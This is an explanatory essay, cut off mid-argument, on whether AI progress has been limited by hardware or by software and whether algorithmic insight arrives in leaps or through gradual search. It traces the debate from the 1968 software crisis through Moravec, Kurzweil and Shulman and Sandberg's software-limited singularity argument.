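# Does software lag hardware in AI, and does algorithmic insight come in leaps or by gradual search?

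## The two questions and the terms they need

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) depends on hardware, the chips that do the arithmetic, and on software, the methods that determine which arithmetic the chips do. Forecasters have long disagreed about whether too little computing power or ignorance of what program to run holds AI back at a given time. They have also disagreed about how programs improve. On the *insight view*, most of the improvement comes from a few large ideas that nobody can predict well. On the *search view*, most of it comes from many small trials, and the pace depends on how much computing and labour people put into them. The answers bear on how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, could arrive and how much warning there would be.

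AI progress is *hardware-limited* when known methods would produce the next advance if given more computing power. It is *software-limited* when there is already enough computing power but the necessary method is missing. Either can be true whether methods come in leaps or by steady search, and there are clear examples of all four combinations.

Deep neural networks were a large idea that had to wait for machines. These are programs in which many layers of simple connected units adjust themselves to examples, and nearly all of today's leading AI systems use them. AI Now Institute's *Compute and AI* describes them as an idea too far ahead of its hardware, which the field ignored for a long time. (Hardware was not the whole of the wait, since the networks also needed the enormous collections of data that the web later supplied.)

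Computer chess before 1997 was short of hardware too, but its methods improved step by step. Programs looked ahead through possible moves and scored the positions they reached, and faster machines looked further. The IBM team behind Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, planned its hardware on the assumption that ten times the speed would add about 200 rating points (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*). The finished machine could examine 200 million positions per second.

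Chess also gives an example of software that was missing and then arrived through gradual search. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern chess program, running on a single personal computer from 1994, would have played at Kasparov's level. So sufficient hardware was on sale years before Deep Blue won, but nobody had the program. Such programs improve in small steps. The developers of Stockfish, a leading free chess engine, test proposed changes with a system called Fishtest, and measuring a change's effect reliably at that level typically takes tens of thousands of games.

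The case that worries forecasters, in which missing software arrives in a leap, is hypothetical. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, from the forecasting research group AI Impacts, sets out the argument that intelligence might rest on one simple method. Discovering that method could bring a jump if nobody has found it yet. If researchers already have it, they only need to gather enough hardware, which one would ordinarily expect to bring gradual progress. AI Impacts judged the argument weak, because people have invented many simple things before and jumps in technology are rare.

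Chess in the 1990s counts as both hardware-limited and software-limited because hardware and software can substitute for each other. IBM used special-purpose chips to get performance that a better program would have provided at almost no cost. A statement about what AI "lacks" therefore always assumes some stock of known methods. When software lags hardware, a new capability arrives suddenly only if the missing insight comes in a leap. If the insight comes in small steps, each step brings a small gain on existing machines.

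### Compute, training and running

*Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations available or used. It is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with fractional parts. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the size of a calculation in total FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each running at a full speed of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, perform about 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a hundred days. "Compute" can also refer more loosely to the chips themselves, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report*.

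In *training*, an algorithm shows a neural network examples and adjusts the strengths of its connections to reduce its mistakes. For a leading model, the main stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. A smaller stage, post-training, then refines the result.

*Running* a model, or *inference*, means using it after training, for instance to answer a question. Each use takes very little compute compared with training, though "reasoning" systems, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, need more.

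Somebody has to find a successful design before anybody can train it, and that search also uses compute. AI Impacts describes a common expectation that the search takes much more compute than training one system, and that training takes much more than running it. If a developer trains a system on 50,000 chips and each copy needs 10 chips to run, the same chips can run 5,000 copies once training ends.

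That arithmetic lies behind the idea of a *hardware overhang*, in which far more hardware already exists than a newly invented AI needs, so many copies, or much faster ones, can run at once. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* also describes the opposite case, in which the software arrives while sufficient hardware is still expensive, and the first powerful systems stay rare for a while. Writers use the term loosely. The post *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that its author asked friends for a definition and got several. The most common was that hardware sufficient for human-level AI already exists, which the author thought useless as a concept. The post's own best candidate is that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. This definition concerns training, whereas the scenario of many copies concerns running an AI that has already been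 trained, and a given stock of chips could be ample for one and too small for the other.

A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to the results of past training runs, that relates a model's error to the resources that went into training it. For compute, a common form is

$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-b}$$

*C* is the training compute and *L* is the error, which for a language model measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. *L*<sub>∞</sub> is the part of the error that no amount of compute removes, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. If *b* is 0.05, for illustration, every tenfold increase in compute shrinks the rest of the error by about 11 percent. Multiplying compute by the same factor gives the same proportional improvement anywhere on the curve. Although the formula is called a law, it summarises past training runs, and applying it to much larger ones is an extrapolation.

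### How to put a number on a better method

*Algorithmic progress* means a better result from the same compute, or the same result from less. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used the first sense in *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released* (2013), which referred to better performance on a fixed amount of hardware. The research institute Epoch AI uses the second. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Epoch AI also counts better training data, and says that "algorithmic" may then be the wrong word.

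To compare methods that improve different things, researchers convert each improvement into compute. The *compute-equivalent gain* of a new method is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to match the old method's result. If the old method needs 100 units of compute to reach some level and the new one needs 25, the gain is 4. Two doublings of chip speed would have the same effect, which would take four years if speed doubled every two years.

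Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, start instead from a fixed amount of compute, *C*. They compare the performance of a model that used *C* with the old method and one that used *C* with the new method. Then they estimate *C′*, the compute the old method would have needed to match the new method's higher performance. The gain is *C′*/*C*. They can estimate *C′* from a scaling law because it is a point further along the old method's curve. The result depends on the test. They warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark (a standard set of test problems) need not make a method as useful overall as five times the training compute, because extra compute tends to help with everything, while teaching a model to use a calculator helps mainly with arithmetic.

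The essay *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* points out that these two procedures can disagree. The method above needs 25 units to reach the level that used to need 100. With the full 100 units, it might reach a level for which the old method would need 600. The gain is then 4 measured downwards and 6 measured upwards. The two answers are the same when the new method saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. They differ for a *scale-dependent innovation*, a method whose gain grows as more compute goes in. According to the essay, there is little reliable experimental evidence on how much the two measures differ in practice.

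Progress is *lumpy* when a few advances carry most of the total gain. Since gains multiply, we can divide the credit fairly by counting doublings. Suppose a field's methods have improved 1,024-fold, which is ten doublings. Progress was smooth if ten methods each contributed a gain of 2. It was lumpy if one method contributed a gain of 128 and three others contributed 2 each, because one method then accounts for seven of the ten doublings. Real gains can overlap, so the combined gain may be smaller than the product of the separate gains. In the language-model experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), a set of changes whose separate gains multiplied to 21.7 yielded only 7.9 together.

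A *discontinuity* is a jump well above the earlier trend, usually measured in years of ordinary progress made at once. In an example from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a quantity growing by 2 units a year stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and subtracting the five years that actually passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred large. On one record of chess programs, it found a jump in 2007 worth slightly more than five years, too small to count as substantial.

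Because AI Impacts' method subtracts elapsed time, it records no discontinuity when a quantity stands still for a century and then makes up the century's expected progress in a day, even though people living through that day would call the change sudden. This matters for lagging software. A field can be lumpy without being discontinuous in this sense, provided that its large steps happen about as often as the old trend would predict.

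### Why the measure decides whether progress looks smooth

Each time a chess program's speed doubles, it examines twice as many positions in the same time, and its rating rises by roughly the same number of points. Thompson and colleagues collected records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that ten times the computing power was associated with 242 more points on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for chess, or about 73 points per doubling. (Programs also improved over those decades, so some of the gain may be due to better programs.) A graph of positions examined therefore curves steeply upwards, while a graph of ratings for the same machines is close to a straight line.

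Ratings are themselves only one choice. On the Elo scale, as *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains, a lead of 400 points makes a player ten times as likely to win as the opponent. That formula and the figure of 242 points together give the score a program could expect against a champion of fixed strength, if it began 484 points behind:

| Computing power, relative to the start | Rating, relative to the champion | Expected score against the champion |
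|---|---|---|
| 1 | −484 | 6% |
| 10 | −242 | 20% |
| 100 | 0 | 50% |
| 1,000 | +242 | 80% |
| 10,000 | +484 | 94% |

The computing power of chess programs grew by 38 percent a year in Thompson and colleagues' data, so each row of the table represents about seven years of growth. The ratings rise steadily, while the score rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. In a long match, the champion would beat the machine for well over a decade, and then the machine would beat the champion. All three measures reflect the same underlying improvement. Many AI benchmarks report the percentage of correct answers, which has a floor and a ceiling like the chess score. Epoch AI cautions that a straight-line relation to compute makes little sense for these benchmarks.

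Whether progress looks gradual or sudden can depend more on the quantity measured than on the scale used. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* compares two measures of language models. Their error in predicting text has fallen fairly steadily, while the length of text they can take in at once grew slowly until around 2022, then rose sharply after researchers introduced FlashAttention, a more efficient way to do one of the central calculations. The essay also reports that, for image recognition, estimates of how quickly the required compute halves can differ by a factor of ten, depending on the performance level chosen.

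Counting in years of ordinary progress, as AI Impacts does, removes part of the difficulty. The count is the same whether the graph shows positions or rating points, provided that one has guessed the right shape for the earlier trend. Counting in years doesn't help with the choice between prediction error and text length. That choice depends on which quantity people care about, and for general AI there is no agreed quantity.

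### Two senses of "sudden"

Even with an agreed measure, "AI could arrive suddenly" can mean two things that are easily confused. It can mean a jump in what the best system can do, so that the best system is weak on Monday and very strong on Tuesday, and nothing in between ever existed. Or it can mean that progress is continuous but little time passes between weak and strong systems. If capability doubles every week for ten weeks, it grows about a thousandfold, yet each week's best system is only twice as good as the last. An observer who looked once a year could not tell this from a jump.

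*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's account of continuous progress. He expects that before there is incredibly powerful AI, there will be AI that is merely very powerful, enough for perhaps 50 percent economic growth but not 100 percent. He also thinks the gap between the two will probably last years. The essay points out that progress would still count as continuous under his definition if the gap were short.

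The two kinds of suddenness have different causes. A jump needs a single large advance, such as one big insight, while a short, unbroken climb can come from a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software and the improved AI then improves it further. AI Impacts argues that in an "intelligence explosion", the older name for such a loop, each step would be only a little faster than the one before, so strictly there would be no discontinuity, although it could look much like one to people. Evidence that AI methods improve in small steps therefore counts against a jump, but it does not show that the climb will be slow. A fast climb also produces weaker systems along the way that people can study and competitors may own too, if only for weeks, whereas a jump produces none.

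## 1968–2000: the claim that software lags, and the reply that it follows hardware

The complaint that software lags hardware began in the 1960s and concerned large, ordinary programs. In October 1968 NATO's science committee brought more than fifty specialists to Garmisch, in Germany, to discuss why such programs so often came late, cost too much and disappointed their users. IBM had put at least 5,000 person-years into OS/360, the operating system for its main family of computers, but it still missed expectations. *Software Engineering* (Naur and Randell, 1969) records a debate over what some participants called the "software crisis" or the "software gap". They mostly meant a gap between promises and results. Hardware came up indirectly, in a position paper arguing that hardware advances and economic pressure had stretched a young technology beyond its limit.

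Several participants thought the alarm was overdone. One pointed out that 99 percent of computers worked tolerably well, and another that sorting and payroll programs caused little trouble while very large systems caused a great deal. Historians have also raised doubts. *Dijkstra's Crisis* (Haigh, 2010) found that the organisers came from a dissident faction within the project to design the programming language Algol, and that no managers responsible for ordinary business programs attended. *Software Engineering Approaches* (Hellige, 2006) considered the account of the crisis greatly exaggerated. Garmisch is therefore good evidence about unusually difficult software, but much weaker evidence about software in general.

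The people there who proposed remedies mostly expected progress to be slow. One saw no way forward except to keep steadily developing the best existing techniques. Another said there was no worse word than "breakthrough" in discussing solutions. So some of the people who made software's lag famous held something close to the view that insight comes by gradual search, at least about programming practice.

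According to Haigh, the phrase "software crisis" entered common use mainly through *The Humble Programmer*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's 1972 Turing Award lecture. Dijkstra recalled that early programmers had blamed their troubles on the limits of their machines, but that the troubles grew when powerful machines arrived. By then, manufacturers were promising a tenfold fall in hardware prices over the next decade. Dijkstra argued that costs would get completely out of balance if programming stayed as clumsy and expensive as it was. For example, if a project splits its budget equally between machines and programming, and only the price of machines falls tenfold, programming will make up 91 percent of the new total.

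Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of OS/360, stated the complaint more carefully. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) saw no single development that would by itself bring a tenfold improvement within a decade. He divided the difficulty of programming in two. *Essential* difficulty lies in working out the program's complex structure of concepts, and *accidental* difficulty lies in putting those concepts into a programming language. For a railway timetable program, deciding what should happen to every connection when one train runs late is essential, and writing the decision in code is accidental. Better languages and faster machines reduce only the accidental part. Removing all of it would make programmers ten times as productive only if it took up nine-tenths of their effort, and Brooks thought past progress had already reduced it below that share.

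Figures that an engineer brought to Garmisch fit this account. On one electronic telephone exchange, the programs that operated the exchange advanced by 515 words of code per person-year, while the compiler, a tool that translates code for the machine, advanced by 2,230. The fourfold difference seems to reflect the problem more than the programmers' equipment. (The operating programs also had 83 programmers to the compiler's 9, so part of it may be the cost of coordinating a large team.)

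Brooks also argued that the anomaly is "not that software progress is so slow" but that hardware progress is so fast. Computers' performance for their price had improved a millionfold in thirty years, doubling about every eighteen months, which no other technology in history had done. He attributed this to a change in manufacturing, from assembling computers out of parts to producing them by an industrial process. Almost every human activity lags behind chips, so the lag alone does not show that something is wrong with software.

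Niklaus Wirth, a Swiss designer of programming languages and another of the Algol dissidents, argued in *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995) that software was getting slower more rapidly than hardware was getting faster, because programs kept growing to fill the machines available. He blamed features that few users needed and companies' haste in writing them.

### Three claims inside one saying

"Software lags hardware" can mean that programmers' productivity grows slowly, as Dijkstra and Brooks said, or that programs waste the speed of new machines, as Wirth said. People who apply the saying to AI usually mean that nobody knows how to write a general AI, however fast the machine is. Evidence of slow productivity growth or wasteful programs does little to support this claim about AI.

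Slow programming is a problem for people who know what they want to build. An airline can say what a reservation system should do, and the work is in getting all of it right. A general AI might need very little code, of a kind nobody has thought of, and then the number of lines a programmer writes in a year would hardly matter. It might instead need more detailed knowledge than programmers could ever write down, but then a machine that learns can take over much of their work. This happened in optical character recognition, in which a program reads printed text. In the late 1980s, on computers that ran about 10 million instructions per second (MIPS), the programs relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that learned unusual typefaces from examples. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) described this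 as a general pattern, with learning replacing handwork as computers became more powerful.

If a program wastes 99 percent of a computer's speed, a rewrite could make it a hundred times faster on the same hardware, but this helps only someone who already has a program worth running. Programmers also accept much of the waste deliberately. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) estimated that sharing the computer among users, writing in a convenient language and running the program through an interpreter (which translates it as it runs) could together leave each researcher at a typical AI centre with a thousandth of the machine's power. He pointed out that a program takes less time to design if it can use more of the machine's power. Some of what Wirth counted as waste therefore helped ease the shortage that troubled Dijkstra.

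A failure in AI could show that the field lacked a method only if the researchers had enough computing power, and Moravec argued that they had never had enough.

### Moravec's case for raw power

Hans Moravec wrote the 1976 essay as a doctoral student at Stanford's AI laboratory. Octopuses, birds and mammals had evolved intelligent behaviour separately, which suggested to him that intelligence need not be so hard to build. He argued that AI lacked computing power, and he compared the problem to flight. An aircraft with a weak engine needs exquisite design, but with enough power, he wrote, "a shingle will fly", and engineers learn most of their aerodynamics from flying bad aeroplanes. In his view, AI researchers were spending their effort on clever ways to save computation, which in some cases might not exist.

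He estimated the shortfall in two ways. First, he assumed that each layer of the brain's visual system does about as much computing as a layer of the retina. That gave 10,000 simple operations per second, each on a whole image of a million points. The laboratory's computer, a PDP-10, took 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He then reduced this figure tenfold because not every operation has to be applied to every part of the picture. Second, he supposed that each of 40 billion neurons either fires or doesn't in each millisecond, and compared the resulting flow of information with the most that a PDP-10 could produce. This gave a gap of about a millionfold. He expected prices to fall a thousandfold in ten years, which would have put a machine equal to the brain within a million-dollar budget by 1986.

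The essay contains an early version of the search view. Moravec argued that with more computing power, researchers could try competing schemes that were then impractical, and the results would suggest improvements, some incremental and some revolutionary. Better programs would in turn help build their successors. He complained that influential colleagues treated AI like theoretical physics, as a hunt for the laws of intelligence, and disdained the idea that it was an engineering problem to be solved by incremental improvements and occasional insights.

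*Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" by Hans Moravec* (1976) answered Moravec within weeks. The comments are unsigned notes in the computer files of John McCarthy, the founder of the Stanford laboratory. Their author doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the existing computing power, a thousand times what Moravec asked for, but thought that existing computers could reach it if programmed well enough. Moravec had also stated that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known, which the author called "simply false".

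The notes support this with a calculation. If a PDP-10 was 1.6 million times too slow, and the eye handles ten images a second, then the machine should fully process one image in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and a newer machine at the laboratory would need nine hours. Anyone who knew a brute-force method for vision could therefore have demonstrated it one picture at a time in 1976.

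This is a good argument against the claim that the method was known, but a weaker one against the claim that more computing power helps people find methods. At 44 hours a trial, one computer can run about 200 trials a year, each on a single picture. A computer a million times faster would finish the same trial in about a sixth of a second. Even according to the notes, the shortest path to AI may well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

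They also hedge on vision, saying only that existing computers could "perhaps" manage it. Moravec, arguing the other side, makes a similar division between tasks in a later essay, *Ripples and Puddles*. He allows that it can seem plausible for reasoning that the hardware is sufficient and only the concepts are missing. But he finds this preposterous for sensing, because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second, enough to swamp the computers of the day. Both sides may have been right about the tasks they mainly had in mind.

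### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec argued in a 1998 article that AI had received almost none of the improvement in computers since 1960. General computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a single AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. This was his reply to the objection that computers had improved enormously since 1960 and AI had not.

For financial reasons, the computing power available to each AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS from the 1970s until around 1990. In the late 1950s the few AI centres had some of the largest computers in existence, which cost as much as a supercomputer did in the 1990s. In the 1960s they used machines costing a few million dollars. Funding was then cut, and for most of the 1970s they worked on ageing PDP-10s that ran at just under 1 MIPS. In the early 1980s many groups bought 1 MIPS machines for $100,000, and by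 the middle of the decade a researcher could have a personal workstation of about the same speed for $10,000. Each gain in the industry's efficiency went into cheaper computers for more researchers. When the price of 1 MIPS fell to $1,000, around 1990, there was no need for cheaper machines, and the power available to each program began to double every year, reaching about 500 MIPS in 1998.

Results then came quickly, including programs that took dictation and vehicles that drove themselves across country. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, and at 1 MIPS the same run would have taken almost five years. Computer companies had supplied chess programs with their best machines since 1960 for the publicity, so these programs had not suffered the same freeze and had improved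 throughout.

This history refutes the simplest argument that AI lacked ideas, which compares AI's small progress with the whole industry's growth in computing power. But it doesn't show that computing power was all AI lacked. Moravec himself reported that support fell partly because early programs had performed poorly, so weak ideas may have helped cause the shortage of machines. Methods and collections of examples also improved in the 1990s. The speech recogniser he described learned from hundreds of hours of recordings of thousands of volunteers, which faster chips alone would not have supplied.

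### From the retina to the brain

The same article revised the estimate of what a brain is worth. Moravec started with the retina because biologists understood it well and because robot vision programs did similar work. A human retina sends signals to the brain along about a million fibres, each reporting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and it handles roughly ten images a second. A robot vision program takes about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore requires

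$$10^{6}\ \text{detections} \times 100\ \text{instructions} \times 10\ \text{per second} = 10^{9}\ \text{instructions per second},$$

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If brain tissue does about as much computing for its size as retinal tissue, the whole brain is worth

$$1{,}000\ \text{MIPS} \times 100{,}000 = 100\ \text{million MIPS},$$

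which is 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second. For memory he counted 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, at one byte each, giving 100 million megabytes. He offered Deep Blue as a check on the speed, but the check works only if one supposes that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, and there was no independent measurement of that.

The last multiplication is the most doubtful step, because the retina does a fixed and simple job and nobody knew whether the cortex was comparable. The estimate also depends on good software. Spread over 100 billion neurons, 100 million MIPS is 1,000 instructions per second for each, which Moravec admitted was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He assumed efficient programs that reproduce what a thousand neurons do together, as an edge detector does for a piece of retina. Somebody would first have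 to find those programs, and without them, copying the brain neuron by neuron would need a bigger computer.

Moravec's own estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain had also risen a hundredfold between 1976 and 1998. His 1976 figure was a million machines of just under 1 MIPS each, or about a million MIPS in total. *Robot Predictions Evolution* recounts an intermediate estimate, scaled by the number of neurons, of 10 trillion operations per second, or 10 million MIPS. The largest supercomputers of 1998 managed a few million MIPS. By the 1976 estimate, they already had enough computing power to match a brain and the software was late, but by the 1998 estimate the hardware was still short by a factor of up to a hundred.

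Errors like these affect a forecast date less than one might expect, because computing power grows exponentially. If it doubles every year, a tenfold error shifts the date by a little over three years. Larger disagreements can shift it by decades. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop accepted Moravec's estimate that parity with the brain was ten to forty years away. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, which might leave hardware ten orders of magnitude short. With yearly doubling, that would add 33 years.

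In 1998 Moravec expected supercomputers to pass the mark within a decade, but he thought nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do what a person could do. The date that mattered to him was when that much computing power would cost about $1,000, which he expected to happen in the 2020s.

### What became of the hardware forecast

The 1976 forecast failed. In 1986 AI researchers were still working with about 1 MIPS, and in 1998 even the largest supercomputers were well below the level Moravec by then thought necessary.

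Moravec's 1998 forecast did much better. By 2010 the largest machines had reached a petaflop, 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and ten times his figure for the brain, and Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, judged that hardware still seemed to be on Moravec's track. Cheap machines were further behind. In a passage that the Foresight Institute quotes, Moravec equated the personal computers of 2008 with a brain weighing about a tenth of a gram. Graphics chips later closed most of the gap. In 2022 Nvidia began selling the RTX 4090, a graphics card with a peak speed of about 83 trillion operations per second, close to 10<sup>14</sup>, for about $1,600. The comparison is loose, because the card reaches that speed by operating on many numbers in parallel, while Moravec had counted the instructions of a general-purpose computer.

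He expected memory and speed to grow together, at about one megabyte per MIPS, as they had throughout the history of computing. But the same card has only 24 gigabytes of memory, about four thousand times less than his figure for the brain.

His estimate was also for running a finished program. At 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, a training run of 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the size of the earlier example with ten thousand chips, would take nearly 30,000 years. Moravec foresaw that manufacturers would train robots on big central computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those inside the robots, and copy the results. Such a computer would still need about 28 years for that run. Knowing when brain-sized hardware will be cheap therefore helps predict when people could afford to run a human-like program if they had one, but helps little in predicting when they could afford to find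 or train it. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast would start from training compute instead.

### Counting the missing ideas

If progress in AI depends on new ideas, forecasters need a way to predict them. The British statistician I. J. Good, who had described the intelligence explosion in the 1960s, tried in 1970 to count the conceptual breakthroughs that remained. A forecaster can turn such a count into a date by assuming a rate. Suppose that five breakthroughs remain and that they come at random, on average once every ten years. The expected wait is then fifty years, with a standard deviation of about 22. After four have come, the last is still ten years away on average, but it has an almost one in ten chance of coming within a year. As the goal gets closer, the uncertainty in such a forecast grows relative to the time remaining, whereas an extrapolation of hardware usually gets more precise.

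The count is the weak point, because researchers can name problems that their programs fail to solve but can't know whether one idea will solve several of them or whether one problem will need dozens of small improvements. A hardware forecaster at least has decades of prices to extrapolate. McCarthy's position, as expressed in the 1976 notes, yields no date, which may be why forecasts based on hardware, which people knew how to measure, attracted more attention.

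Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, tried to take both into account. His 1993 article predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because hardware was improving steadily. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and he kept to those dates in 2010. But he thought that devising the software would probably be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts and experimentation". In that case, he wrote, self-aware machines would not arrive until hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. On this account, hardware sets the earliest date, and the search for software adds a delay during which hardware keeps improving. Vinge also thought the decisive step might surprise the researchers who took it, and he imagined them protesting that they had only been adjusting some parameters.

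## 2000–2012: the argument that late software means a sudden arrival

Vinge expected the search for software to delay general AI while hardware kept improving. Over the next two decades, critics of such forecasts argued that the delay would be very long. In 2010 the researchers Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg concluded that such a delay would make the arrival of AI more abrupt, because an enormous stock of hardware would be ready to run the software when it came.

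### Slow software and a complicated brain

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, made the best-known complaint about software in this period. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) attacked the belief that software would improve along with computer chips, which were improving exponentially under Moore's law. He thought software was, if anything, getting slower. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index its files, while his new one took all night, though it was far faster and held far more.

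Part of Lanier's explanation was that the work in many tasks grows faster than the data. If a program compares every file with every other, twice as many files means about four times as many comparisons, so a machine twice as fast still takes twice as long. Lanier blamed most of the rest on what he called brittleness. A program tends to fail outright when something unexpected happens, so each new piece of code has to fit the old pieces exactly, and the burden of old code grows with the program.

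These are complaints about waste and slow programming, much like those of Wirth and Dijkstra, and they have little bearing on whether anyone can find a method for general AI. Lanier wrote only briefly about that question, arguing that somebody would have to write the software that started machines improving themselves, and that people had given no sign of being able to write it. He saw no evidence that Moore's law could outpace software's problems without "additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". Even some of his opponents thought it was obvious that software had failed to keep up with hardware, including Molloy (2000), who answered the essay on an internet mailing list.

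Lanier also argued against the search view. In every example he knew, the parts of a system that can change quickly can't change very much. Germs soon develop resistance to a new drug, but would need a very long time to evolve into owls. By this reasoning, cheap computing would let people try many variations on existing programs without producing a new kind of program. He relied on analogy and gave no measurements.

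The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the most prominent forecaster of machine intelligence at the time, replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that software was improving exponentially too. His example was speech recognition. In 1985, a $5,000 program had a vocabulary of 1,000 words and needed three hours of training. By the time of his reply, a $50 program had a vocabulary of 100,000 words and needed five minutes. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years and that the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every year. If those rates held for thirty years, however, hardware would improve about a billionfold and programmers' productivity only 32-fold, so even by Kurzweil's figures software would fall further and further behind.

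Kurzweil planned to close the gap by copying methods from the brain, rather than by having programmers write more code. He described the brain as several hundred regions with different designs. One researcher, Lloyd Watts, had already modelled more than a dozen regions that process sound, and a speech recogniser that used the models could pick out one speaker against background noise. Kurzweil expected detailed models of all the regions within thirty years. In the same reply, he predicted that $1,000 would buy brain-equivalent hardware in 2020 and that the software would arrive around 2030. If prices kept halving every year, $1,000 would by then buy about a thousand brains' worth of computing, so even the leading optimist's forecast put hardware well ahead of software.

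In October 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves challenged this plan in *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They were answering Kurzweil's forecast of a *singularity*, a point at which ever-smarter machines surpass all human abilities, by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes their reasoning. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people must understand the brain in scientific detail, duplicate brains, or build something equivalent from scratch. Science would have to accelerate massively to reach a detailed understanding by 2045, because researchers have barely begun.

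Allen and Greaves gave a reason to expect progress to slow, which they called the *complexity brake*. The more deeply scientists understand a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further, and the more complicated their theories become. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison of the brain with a bird. A wiring diagram of the brain would not be enough, just as a bird's complete anatomy would not tell a programmer how to simulate its flight without knowledge of how the parts work together.

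Kurzweil answered the claim that the brain is too complex by pointing to the human genome. Without its repetitions, the genome contained only about 23 million bytes of information, less than the Microsoft Word program of the time. The brain's initial design must fit within that, and the rest comes from growth and experience. This limits how much a designer would have to specify, though the right specification could still be hard to find. In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), he complained that Allen and Greaves had ignored his 2005 book, which he had written partly to answer critics who thought software was "stuck in the mud". He also cited a 43-million-fold speed-up in solving one kind of planning problem, which came from both better algorithms and faster machines.

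The complexity brake may be real, but it doesn't support a confident date. Allen and Greaves also wrote that scientific progress is irregular, with "unpredictable flashes of insight" interrupting slow laboratory work, and that major breakthroughs don't come when people predict them. If so, the breakthrough AI needs could come early, and unpredictability by itself doesn't support their view that it would take a very long time.

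### Shulman and Sandberg's argument

At a conference in Munich in October 2010, Shulman, of the institute that later became MIRI, and Sandberg, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined an argument that they found in Moravec and other forecasters. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarised it in three premises:

1. Moore's law will bring cheap processors with the power of a human brain by, for example, 2040.
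2. Cheap processors of that power will lead to human-level AI within thirty years.
3. Human-level AI will lead to an intelligence explosion.

Together these put the explosion at 2070 or earlier. The published abstract of Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) allows two decades for the software and puts human-level AI before 2060. The dates are examples, and the rest of the argument does not depend on them.

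Sandberg found the first premise pretty plausible. He found the third moderately plausible, because people could copy a skilled AI and run it fast, and because humans did not evolve to be good at AI research. Critics such as Lanier had mostly attacked the second premise, arguing that having good hardware does not mean knowing how to program it.

Shulman and Sandberg spent much of the talk on evidence about the second premise. In many areas, they found only a weak link between better hardware and better AI. Hardware had clearly helped with chess, computer vision, text processing and the use of larger collections of data. It had also helped indirectly, because cheap computers drew more people into computer science. But better software often seemed to bring bigger jumps. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine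 intelligence had not improved as radically.

That last comparison is weaker than it looks. As Moravec had pointed out, AI programs benefited from almost none of that growth before about 1990. A billionfold increase is also only thirty doublings. If each doubling adds a fixed amount to what a program can do, as with chess ratings, there is no reason to expect intelligence to grow in proportion to hardware.

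Shulman and Sandberg inferred that AI might be limited by *serial bottlenecks*, steps that have to be done in order, so that adding people or machines can't shorten the total time by much. Ten thousand people working for one year do as many person-years of research as a thousand people working for ten, but they probably won't get as far. Some ideas occur to people only after they have absorbed earlier ones, and researchers can't plan the next experiment until they have the last one's results. If the missing software depends on a long chain of such steps, progress will be slow and intermittent, and perhaps unpredictable, however cheap computers become.

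The conclusion depends on how much hardware is available when the first human-level AI runs. Suppose first that hardware was the obstacle. Researchers then already know roughly what to do, so they will build the AI as soon as the most expensive computer they can afford is just powerful enough. Little computing power will be left to run more copies, and the AI's effective intelligence can grow only about as fast as people add hardware.

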